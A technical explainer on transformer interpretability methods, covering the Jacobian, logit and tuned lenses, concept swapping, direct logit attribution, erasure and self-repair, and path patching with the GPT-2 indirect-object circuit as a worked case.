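| Lens | Map applied to the stream | A's logit after the head |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | 1 |
| Jacobian lens | Average derivative of later layers | 1.5 |
| Tuned lens | Affine map trained to match the final output | 3 |

The stream currently holds 1 for A, so the Jacobian lens stays closer to its contents. But this advantage depends on the corpus. If the neuron were on in half the prompts, the Jacobian lens would give A a logit of 3.5, which is more than the model's final value, because a derivative does not include the MLP's threshold of 3. An average derivative leaves out later computation only to the extent that small changes do not trigger it.

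The Jacobian lens also differs from the other two in counting effects on later positions, and much of its measured gain comes from this. When Gurnee and colleagues tested variants of their method, those restricted to the current position recovered intermediate concepts only slightly better than the logit lens did. They nevertheless describe their qualitative results as robust to whether later positions are included.

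Later positions matter because a model often computes something well before outputting it. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Texas" is an unlikely next word after "Dallas", but the model needs it at later positions to produce "Austin". At the city's token, the Jacobian lens ranked the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. Neither lens ever ranked a wrong state in its top five.

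### How well the lenses recover intermediate steps

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts in which the model should compute a known concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted how often each lens ranked that concept near the top in at least one layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhyme planning and misspelt words. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost none of the concepts in two sets. A Jacobian lens fitted on only ten prompts beat both alternatives.

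The lenses ranked differently when they measured how well each one matched the model's own next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the Jacobian lens's weaker match as a strength, because they wanted to find intermediate concepts, not anticipate the output. A single score for "lens quality" would be misleading because the ranking depends on what is measured.

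In roughly the first third of the Claude models, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form that an average derivative over so many later layers cannot pick up. They also found a change at about the same depth without using the lens. They blended the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the stream changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

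That result makes the boundary less likely to be purely an artefact, but it does not show that the early layers contain nothing readable. The boundary also varies between models and types of content. In Gemma, Zahedi and colleagues could already find the US state at layer 7, about a fifth of the way through the model. For cities outside the United States, where the intermediate step is a country, the median was layer 15.

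### Swapping one concept for another

A word can be readable in the stream without affecting what the model does next. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging two concepts in the stream and letting the model continue. Let v_s and v_t be the Jacobian lens directions for the old and new words, and V the matrix with these two columns. The edit measures how much of each direction the vector h contains, swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest alone:

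c = V⁺h

h' = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the best-fitting pair of amounts even when the directions are not perpendicular. If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edited vector contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, even though the prompt doesn't name the animal. Swapping it for "ant" changes Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps produced the answer for the new concept in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

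The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", so swapping it could edit the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model uses the concept before it has the answer. A partial reproduction outside Anthropic, on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, gave less clear results, with the two kinds of swap working about equally well on some prompts.

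Other swaps changed what the model could report but not how it wrote. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made it name French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in both kinds of task, so the readings alone could not have shown this difference.

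Zahedi and colleagues found a similar gap between two positions in a single prompt. In the Dallas question, "Texas" can be read at the "Dallas" token and, from layer 23, at the last token. When they swapped in another state at the city's token, adding the new direction at four times the strength of the one removed, the model answered with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same swap at the last token worked in at most 8% of pairs. On the Dallas prompt, the last-token swap made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". The model evidently computes the capital from the information at the city's token, although a chart of readings shows "Texas" in both places.

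The best direction for an edit also depends on the edit's purpose. At the city's token, swaps along the logit lens's directions succeeded in only 38% of the pairs. But for making the last token produce a particular word, the logit lens's direction started working at layers 6 to 8, depending on the task, and the Jacobian lens's only at layers 22 to 30. The logit lens's direction is the unembedding's, so a vector added along it reaches the output through the skip connections. The Jacobian lens's direction is the one that later layers usually turn into the word, and no position follows the last token to use it. For the same word, the cosine similarity of the two directions rose from 0.06 (nearly perpendicular) at layer 8 to 0.79 at layer 33. This rise is more direct evidence of drift than the covariance matrices, though it depends on the Jacobian lens having found the right early direction.

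### Words the Jacobian lens misses

Each direction in the Jacobian lens belongs to one token, so the lens can label only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the analyst has to notice that they belong together. The readout is also an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication of how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues expect that the lack of single-token names for some concepts explains some of their failed swaps, and they have begun to derive directions for longer phrases.

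Averaging causes a different problem. Zahedi and colleagues could seldom change an antonym or a translation by swapping the source word, even though replacing the whole vector at that position worked in 80% to 88% of cases. The vector therefore contained the information, but the lens did not recover it. Words with more dictionary senses, such as "flat" (24 senses in WordNet, compared with one for "decorative"), ranked worse at their own token in the early layers. A country's name has much the same effect in every context, so that effect survives the averaging, while the effects of an ambiguous word partly cancel. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reaches a compatible view. It predicts a feature's prominence in the lens from the size of its effect and the consistency of that effect across contexts and distances in the text, and tests the predictions on a small transformer.

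Several groups have tried to average more selectively. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the Jacobian's magnitude comes from nearby positions and a few special ones, and proposes discarding the weakest pairs of positions as noise. The J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues used to look for hidden behaviours in altered models, sorts positions into eight clusters, averages each cluster separately and then weights the results. Setting the weights requires tasks with known intermediate steps, so the lens is no longer derived from the model alone.

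Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lenses to translate changes in a model's weights into words, and looked for the word that revealed the hidden behaviour. The J++-lens ranked that word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens usually helped within single layers but seldom when they combined layers, because it raised the ranks of the same unrelated words in many layers.

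### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent experimenter compared the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. The main test used 60 prompts that were not used to fit the Jacobian lens, and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's final predicted token at each layer. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Small, the logit lens typically ranked the token in about the top 50 at every layer, while the Jacobian lens ranked it in the thousands in early layers.

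A programming error is unlikely to explain the Jacobian lens's poor results. With J_l set to the identity, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the real network. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of the original 30 made little difference. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the early layers by a factor of about 20, but the Jacobian lens was still far behind.

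However, the main test measured agreement with the next token, and the Jacobian lens also came last on that measure in Anthropic's own comparison. The GPT-2 result therefore agrees with the original paper and does not contradict its claim about intermediate concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was less drift to correct.

A further test, closer to the original claim, scored both lenses on the next five tokens of the text. The Jacobian lens again did worse, by a factor of several thousand in probability on GPT-2 Small. This result is harder to explain than the earlier one because the lens counts effects on later positions. But the lens averages over many contexts and does not forecast a particular text. "Texas" at the "Dallas" token correctly identifies an intermediate step, but this test would mark it wrong unless the word appeared within the next five tokens.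 The experimenter did not look for known intermediate concepts or try any swaps, so it is still unknown whether the Jacobian lens finds such concepts in GPT-2.

Another experimenter traced part of the problem in GPT-2 Medium to the matrix J_l. Its strongest directions, which favoured punctuation and grammatical words, had about ten times the effect of the direct route through the skip connections. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_l restores some weight to that route. In a small sample at layer 12, this raised the Jacobian lens's agreement with the model's next token from below the logit lens's 0.275 to 0.294. The GPT-2 results show that the Jacobian lens is not better than the logit lens for every purpose. The evidence for its main use is stronger on larger models. The Qwen reproduction recovered several of the original findings with a lens fitted on 25 prompts, and edits in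 the Gemma experiments confirmed that the model used some of the intermediate concepts the lens displayed.

### Contents without causes

Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. Gurnee and colleagues found that 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the Jacobian lens's list in that order as depth increases. They then replaced parts of the stream and confirmed that the model used the values at those depths. The sequence is good evidence that the model works through the sum in steps, but it does not show which heads and MLPs doubled 21, or how.

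A lens applied to the stream vector alone can't identify which component put B into the stream, because the sum doesn't show where each part came from. In the toy model, the embedding is (1, 0) and the head writes (0, 4). If these were swapped, the total would still be (1, 4) and every lens would give the same reading. To find the source of B, an analyst has to keep the writes separate and pass each one through the unembedding on its own.

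## Splitting a logit among components

Direct logit attribution takes the dot product of a token's unembedding direction with each component's write, instead of with the total of the writes. The results add up to the token's logit if the final normalisation's divisor is held fixed.

### From the unrolled sum to one term per component

With w_c for the write of component c, and the embedding counted as a component, the unrolled sum is

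x_L = Σ_c w_c

Let σ be the divisor in the final RMSNorm, G the diagonal matrix of its learned weights, and u_t token t's direction in the unembedding. Then

logit of t = u_t · (G x_L / σ) = Σ_c u_t · (G w_c / σ)

Component c's term in the sum is its attribution. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats σ as a fixed coefficient, which keeps the split exact. In GPT-2 Small, the method splits one logit into 157 attributions plus a constant from the bias vectors.

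The toy model has no normalisation, so its attributions are the coordinates of the writes.

| Component | Write | Logit of A | Logit of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Attention head | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| MLP | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The head gets all the credit for B and none for A, despite its total effect of 2 on A's logit.

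### Heads, neurons and source tokens

An analyst can split a write further if it is itself a sum. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count anything that adds its output to the stream as a component, from whole layers down to heads and neurons. A neuron with activation a and output vector v contributes a (u_t · G v / σ) to the logit of token t. Since v is fixed, an analyst can tell from the weights alone which tokens' logits the neuron raises and which it lowers, but needs a prompt to know by how much.

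A head's write is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its attribution at position i also splits by source:

Σ_(j ≤ i) a_ij u_t · (G W_O W_V x_j / σ)

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums these terms over two parts of a prompt to compare how much each part contributes to the first token of the response. The terms belong to positions, not strictly to words, because by the middle of a model the stream at position j also contains information that heads in earlier layers brought there from other positions. A large term for "Dallas" may therefore reflect something the model computed at that position from the rest of the sentence.

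### Why analysts compare two logits

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 3 and 4 give the same prediction as logits of 103 and 104. A component that raises all logits equally can therefore have a large attribution without affecting the prediction. McGrath and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. Others use the difference between the logits of the predicted token and one chosen alternative. Each write's contribution to that difference is a single dot product with the difference between the two tokens' directions. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the toy model it is 1, so B is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as A.

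When an analyst splits a logit difference among components, the result depends on which two tokens are compared. A head that raises the logits of "dog" and "cat" equally contributes nothing to the difference between them, even if it is the reason the model predicts an animal.

Some questions concern a choice between two tokens. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions in which a language model wrote a wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation but did the remaining arithmetic correctly. They measured how much each MLP layer contributed to the difference between the logits of the written sign and the other sign. Late layers contributed most in all five models they analysed this way. Layer 79 of Llama-3.3-70B, the last layer, favoured whichever sign the model was writing, while layers 75 and 78 of Qwen-2.5-72B favoured the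 minus whether the model was writing a plus or a minus. The logit of a single sign could not have separated these two patterns, because a layer may raise both logits at once.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

To decide whether a component matters, researchers compare the model's output with its output when the component's write is replaced. The replacement may be zero, an average write, or the component's write on another prompt. Removing a component in any of these ways is called ablation. Let z be the original write, M(z) the sum of the later writes that follow from it, and Y(z, M) the logit. With zero as the replacement, and leaving everything earlier unchanged:

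- The total effect is Y(z, M(z)) − Y(0, M(0)).
- The direct effect is Y(z, M(z)) − Y(0, M(z)), with the later writes held fixed.
- The indirect effect is Y(z, M(z)) − Y(z, M(0)). The write stays, and later components write what they would have written without it.

If σ is frozen, the logit is a sum, so the total effect is exactly the direct effect plus the indirect effect. When the component's output is replaced with zero, the direct effect is the component's attribution, u_t · (G z / σ). For any other replacement, the direct effect is that attribution minus the replacement's own attribution.

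Direct logit attribution therefore estimates only the direct effect. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as W_U(a + R(a)), where a is a head's write and R is all subsequent computation. Attribution measures W_U a and omits the effect through R. McGrath and colleagues point out that a component at an earlier position has no direct effect on the prediction, because its write can reach the last position only through an attention head. On a prompt of 100 tokens, 99 positions have an attribution of zero, however much the answer depends on what the model computed there.

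### Writes that later heads erase

Attribution assumes that what a component writes to the stream is still there at the end of the model, but a later component may have cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues saw signs of such cancellation. They suspected that it frees up space in the stream and called it "memory management". Space should be scarce because, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

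To see how this affects attribution, suppose an early head writes (5, 0). A middle layer reads that vector and writes (0, 3), and a later head erases the early head's write by adding (−5, 0). The embedding contributes nothing.

| Component | Write | Attribution to A | Attribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early head | (5, 0) | +5 | 0 |
| Middle layer | (0, 3) | 0 | +3 |
| Erasing head | (−5, 0) | −5 | 0 |
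| Total | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |

Without the early head, the other two components would have nothing to respond to, and the final state would be (0, 0). A's logit would still be 0, but B's would fall from 3 to 0. The early head's attribution is nevertheless 5 for A and 0 for B, so it seems to raise A's logit strongly, while the erasing head seems to lower it strongly.

The early head's direct effect on A's logit is still +5. If the early head's write were removed and the erasing head still wrote (−5, 0), A's logit would fall to −5. But the erasing head's write depends on the early head's, so removing the early head from the real model never produces that state.

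Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. They measured how much of a write b is present in another vector a with the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|²

The ratio is 1 if a contains all of b, 0 if it contains none of b, and negative if it points against b. The researchers tracked each component's write through the later states of the stream on 300 samples of the model's training text. In one notable case, the ratio for a first-layer head rose to about 1 when the head wrote, stayed there through the second layer, and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the first-layer head's output.

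The six heads might have written in that direction regardless of what was in the stream. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first-layer head's output from the input the third-layer heads used to compute their values, and changed nothing else. The ratio after the third layer's attention then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were evidently reading that output and cancelling it.

The researchers also attributed the difference between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 text samples. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on the first-layer head. The two sets of attributions were correlated at −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution. This is less than the 90.7% they cancelled of the write itself, but it is enough to make either score misleading on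 its own.

They also looked for tokens that the first-layer head's write happened to favour, and built a prompt for each. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and the head has a sizeable attribution to "bottom" over "top". This attribution barely changed when the researchers fed the head unrelated text instead, so the head could not have been using the sentence. An analyst who saw only the attribution could easily conclude that the head helps to work out the answer. Feeding unrelated text to the other heads that scored highest on these prompts greatly changed their attributions.

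Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, using four prompts chosen to mislead, so their results don't show how common the problem is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) provides evidence of a related pattern in four larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that classify statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually varied the strength of those neurons' signal and measured how the contributions of later neurons and other directions changed. Of 81 later directions, 52 worked against the signal in proportion to its strength, and 16 passed it on. They chose directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other directions. The 52 opposing directions counteract the signal's effect on the verdict, but they don't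 necessarily erase the vector itself.

### Attribution compared with removal

McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's attribution with the effect of removing that layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, removing the layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's attribution. One might expect the drop to be at least as large as the attribution, because removal also deprives later components of the layer's output. The two measures correlated poorly except in late layers.

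Part of the explanation is erasure, in which late MLP layers tended to lower the top token's logit but lowered it less when the researchers removed an attention layer that had been raising it. Another part is backup, in which some attention layers raised the logit more when an earlier attention layer was removed. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they offset about 70% of the drop in the logit. Researchers call any such compensation self-repair.

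In the intact model, erasure appears as a large positive term and a large negative one. A backup component may have no attribution until something else fails, so the intact split doesn't show that the main component is replaceable. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like backup is opposition that was already present and weakens when its target disappears. The linear responses they measured support this for the directions they tested.

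Rushing and Nanda measured the same gap for single heads on ordinary text. If a head has an attribution of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work. For some heads, the attribution on a given token was almost useless for predicting how much the logit would fall when the head was removed.

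### The measurements in *Through the Looking Glass*

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, splits a logit among individual neurons and individual coordinates of each head's value vector. The main test model, which Oskin trained with the GPT-2 Small architecture, has 46,080 such pieces. Their contributions largely cancel. In a typical prediction, the contributions against the chosen token added up to about 20 times the net result, while the median across 18 models was seven times.

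With so much cancellation, the number of pieces behind a prediction depends on how the analyst counts them. Ranking the pieces by signed contribution and adding them until they reach 90% of the net total takes 53 pieces. Ignoring the signs and aiming for 90% of the absolute total takes 23,971. Oskin prefers the signed count, arguing that most of the cancelling contributions come from the model managing the stream. The signed count gives a shorter list, but it can still include a piece that a later head erased. For example, if three pieces contribute +5, +1 and −5, the net is 1 and the signed count stops after the +5 piece, even though the −5 may come from a later head erasing it.

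The signed ranking therefore needs a separate test. Oskin tested it by removing the top-ranked pieces at the position where the model makes the prediction. If attribution measured the effect of removal, the logit would fall by the sum of the removed pieces' contributions.

| Pieces removed | Actual fall in the logit, as a share of the predicted fall |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 64 | 47% |

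About half of the predicted loss did not occur. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining pieces, which compute something different once the others are removed. The final normalisation also rescales every logit after a removal, so Oskin repeats the comparison using the difference between the predicted token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens. The two measures rarely differed on the direction of the effect in this model, but they often did in the original GPT-2.

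The ranking was still informative. Removing the top 128 pieces changed nearly every prediction, while removing the same number at random changed at most 5%. For single pieces, the share of credit had a correlation of 0.60 with the loss from removal. Removing a piece with less than 5% of the credit caused an average loss of about a third of a logit, compared with over two logits for pieces with more than 15%.

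Ranking pieces by direct credit was much less useful for finding a set that could produce the prediction alone. For 115 predictions, Oskin searched for a small set of pieces that still gave the same token when every other piece at that position was set to zero. The median set had eight pieces. The same number of top-ranked pieces reproduced the token in only 7% of cases, probably because many of them depend on inputs from pieces with little direct credit.

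### When to rely on the split

Attribution is most reliable for components near the end of the model, because few later components can read their output. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the last MLP layer, so its direct effect equals its total effect, apart from the change in the normalisation's divisor. A head in the last block has only that block's MLP after it, while a head in the first block of gpt-oss-120b has 71 later attention and MLP layers that could use, amplify or erase what it writes.

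*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks heads in two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, by a form of direct attribution and by the effect of removing each head. Both rankings put the top heads mostly in the upper layers. They disagree mainly on several heads in Gemma's first layer, which had high attributions but little effect when removed. The paper suggests that parallel routes made up for their absence. The result would be the same if later layers erased what these heads wrote, and the two rankings alone can't distinguish these explanations.

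Even in late layers, the credit a component receives may not match the effect of removing it. In Oskin's model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much credit as the earlier half, yet removing the top 16 pieces changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half. Agarwal and colleagues found late layers that favoured the written sign in Phi-4, much as in the other models. Subtracting the sign direction from the stream reversed 13 of 14 minus-sign errors on one task in Llama, but almost none in Phi-4, where about 15 layers wrote the sign redundantly and by a wide margin.

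Earlier components can also have accurate attributions if they mainly write to the output. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a transformer that fills in digits on a grid with rows, columns and boxes. Attribution indicated that certain heads in the middle layers lower the logits of digits already present in a column. Replacing those heads' outputs with their averages removed the suppression, as expected from the attributions.

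Janiak and colleagues recommend checking attributions on prompts with different correct answers, since a contribution that stays the same whatever the answer tends to average out. They also recommend activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its value from another run and recomputes the later layers. In the example with the erasing head, patching the early head would reveal its effect on B but not that the effect passes through the middle layer, because the patch changes the input to every later component.

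## Testing single routes with path patching

Path patching replaces a component's write in the input of one later component and leaves it in place everywhere else. In the example with the erasing head, removing the early head's write from only the middle layer's input lowers B's logit from 3 to 0. The early head therefore supports B through the middle layer, although its attribution to B is zero.

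### From activation patching to path patching

The older method, activation patching, replaces a component's write for all later components at once. It goes by several other names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model:

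1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every component's write.
2. Run it on a second prompt that lacks the information of interest, and store those writes too.
3. Run it on one of the prompts again, but replace one component's write with the stored value from the other. Later components recompute as usual.

Putting a component's write from the second prompt into a run on the original tests whether the component's information is necessary for the answer. The reverse tests whether that information is enough to restore the answer. Either way, the change in the output is a total effect across all routes, so it doesn't show which route carried the information.

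Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to separate the routes. For a sending head and a receiver, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the writes.
2. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's write from the second prompt, holding every other head's write at its original value. Record what the receiver would read.
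3. Run it on the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one. Everything after the receiver recomputes.
4. Compare the output with the original output.

The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a head, or the final state of the residual stream. Step 2 recomputes the MLPs, so a route that Wang and colleagues call direct may pass through MLPs but not through other heads. Stricter versions hold the MLPs fixed too.

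In the strict version, the receiver's new input is simple to write down. With x for the stream that the receiver reads, w for the sender's original write and w' for its write on the second prompt,

new input = x − w + w'

This works because x is a sum and w is one of its terms. In a plain network, layer 20 reads only the output of layer 19, which contains no separate term for layer 2. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives the general rule for drawing a transformer as a graph. If a component computes f(a + b), the graph has one edge from a to f and another from b to f. Every component therefore has an edge to every later one.

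Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to routes of any length. They write out the whole computation and give each occurrence of the input its own label. For two layers:

output = x_a + f_0(x_b) + f_1(x_c + f_0(x_d))

Each label belongs to one route from input to output. To test the route through both layers, path patching uses the second prompt for x_d and the original prompt for the other three labels.

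### The two routes in the toy model

In the toy model, the head writes (0, 4), which reaches the logits both directly and through the MLP. Here the replacement write is zero.

| Where the head's write is set to zero | MLP's write | Final state | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (2, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| In the final sum only | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 | −4 |
| In the MLP's input only | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | −2 | 0 |
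| In both | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | −2 | −4 |

The two routes add up to the total because they meet only in the final addition. Routes that meet inside a nonlinear function usually don't add up. Suppose a second MLP follows the first and writes (0, max(0, x1 + x2 − 5)). On this prompt it reads (3, 4) and writes (0, 2), which raises B's logit to 6. Three of the head's routes now affect B:

- Cutting the direct route to the logits lowers B by 4.
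- Cutting the route through the second MLP alone lowers B by 2.
- Cutting the route through the first MLP and then the second also lowers B by 2.

These add up to 8, but removing the head altogether lowers B by only 6. The second MLP's neuron needs both of its inputs, so cutting either one switches it off. The separate tests therefore count its 2 points twice. If either input were enough to keep the neuron fully on, each test would show no effect and the 2 points would go uncounted.

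### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, and the average difference was 3.56. For the second prompt that path patching requires, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice.

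Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the difference between the two names' logits. Three of them attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit, so they were called name movers. The researchers then used path patching to look for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four. With those four routes patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John". After two more rounds, the researchers reached the heads that detect the repeated name.

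| Class of head | Number | What the heads do in the example | Route tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output | To the logits |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | To the logits |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | To the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
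| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another mechanism | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" | To the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing | To the logits, after removing the name movers |

Path patching showed which heads affect which, but not what they compute, so the researchers tested each class's function separately. For example, they passed a range of names through the name movers' value and output matrices and converted the results into tokens. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with altered names or word order. They found that these heads pass on both the repeated name and its position,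 and that the position matters more.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23%, while adding one that repeated "John" lowered it to 0.4%.

To check the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the writes of every head outside it with averages. The circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. This checks the list of heads but not the routes between them, because each head could still send its write to every later component. On a copying task in Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing edges of the selected components than when they kept only the selected edges.

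### Doubts about completeness

Wang and colleagues' own tests showed that their circuit was incomplete. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left the circuit and the full model 3.09 logits apart, 87% of the original logit difference.

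Even the 87% score for the whole circuit depends on how the researchers removed the other heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that seemingly minor changes in the removal method can greatly change such scores. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for this circuit, on a scale where the full model scores 1. Replacing the excluded heads' writes with averages gave 0.956, and replacing them with writes from individual prompts gave 0.644.

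Zhang, Geng and colleagues then tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. With averages as replacements, the circuit reproduced nearly all of GPT-2's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. The circuit gives the right answer on most of the prompts GPT-2 gets wrong, so it can't explain those failures. On a separate set of prompts, adding 63 more combinations of head and position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random combinations of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

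The researchers used path patching to find out what the added heads contribute, and found that one influence came from the object in the sentence. Replacing the information from a word like "bone" with that from "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the choice of name partly through heads the original study had found, by a route it had left out.

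A model may also have no single circuit for a task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced individual prompts and found that GPT-2's circuit for this task depends strongly on the order of the names. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task and found that circuits with different edges carried out the same computation. The model may therefore be able to use an edge that is missing from one extracted circuit.

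### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the eight backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour, which they named the Hydra effect, in their Chinchilla model, which DeepMind had trained without dropout.

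They measured how much each layer contributed to the top token before and after replacing one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The relation between a layer's direct effect and how much later layers compensated for its removal was closest at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation.

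Removing a component can understate its role. Suppose a head raises the correct logit by 4, and a later head adds 3 only when the first head's write is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the logit by only 1, although that head contributed 4 in the intact model. Path patching its route to the logits lowers the logit by 4, because the later head stays frozen. The drop of 1 measures how much the model depends on the head, while the drop of 4 measures how much the head contributed in that run.

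Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair by individual neurons on ordinary text. For one head in Llama-7B, the single most responsive neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons that compensated varied with the prompt, so an analyst can't simply disable a fixed set of them before running the test. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

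They also found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text, with nothing removed. These heads started copying when the researchers gave them the stream that the earlier name movers read. This may be because several heads respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and the first to act cancels it. That explanation doesn't cover every case, since induction and previous-token heads seem to have no such backup.

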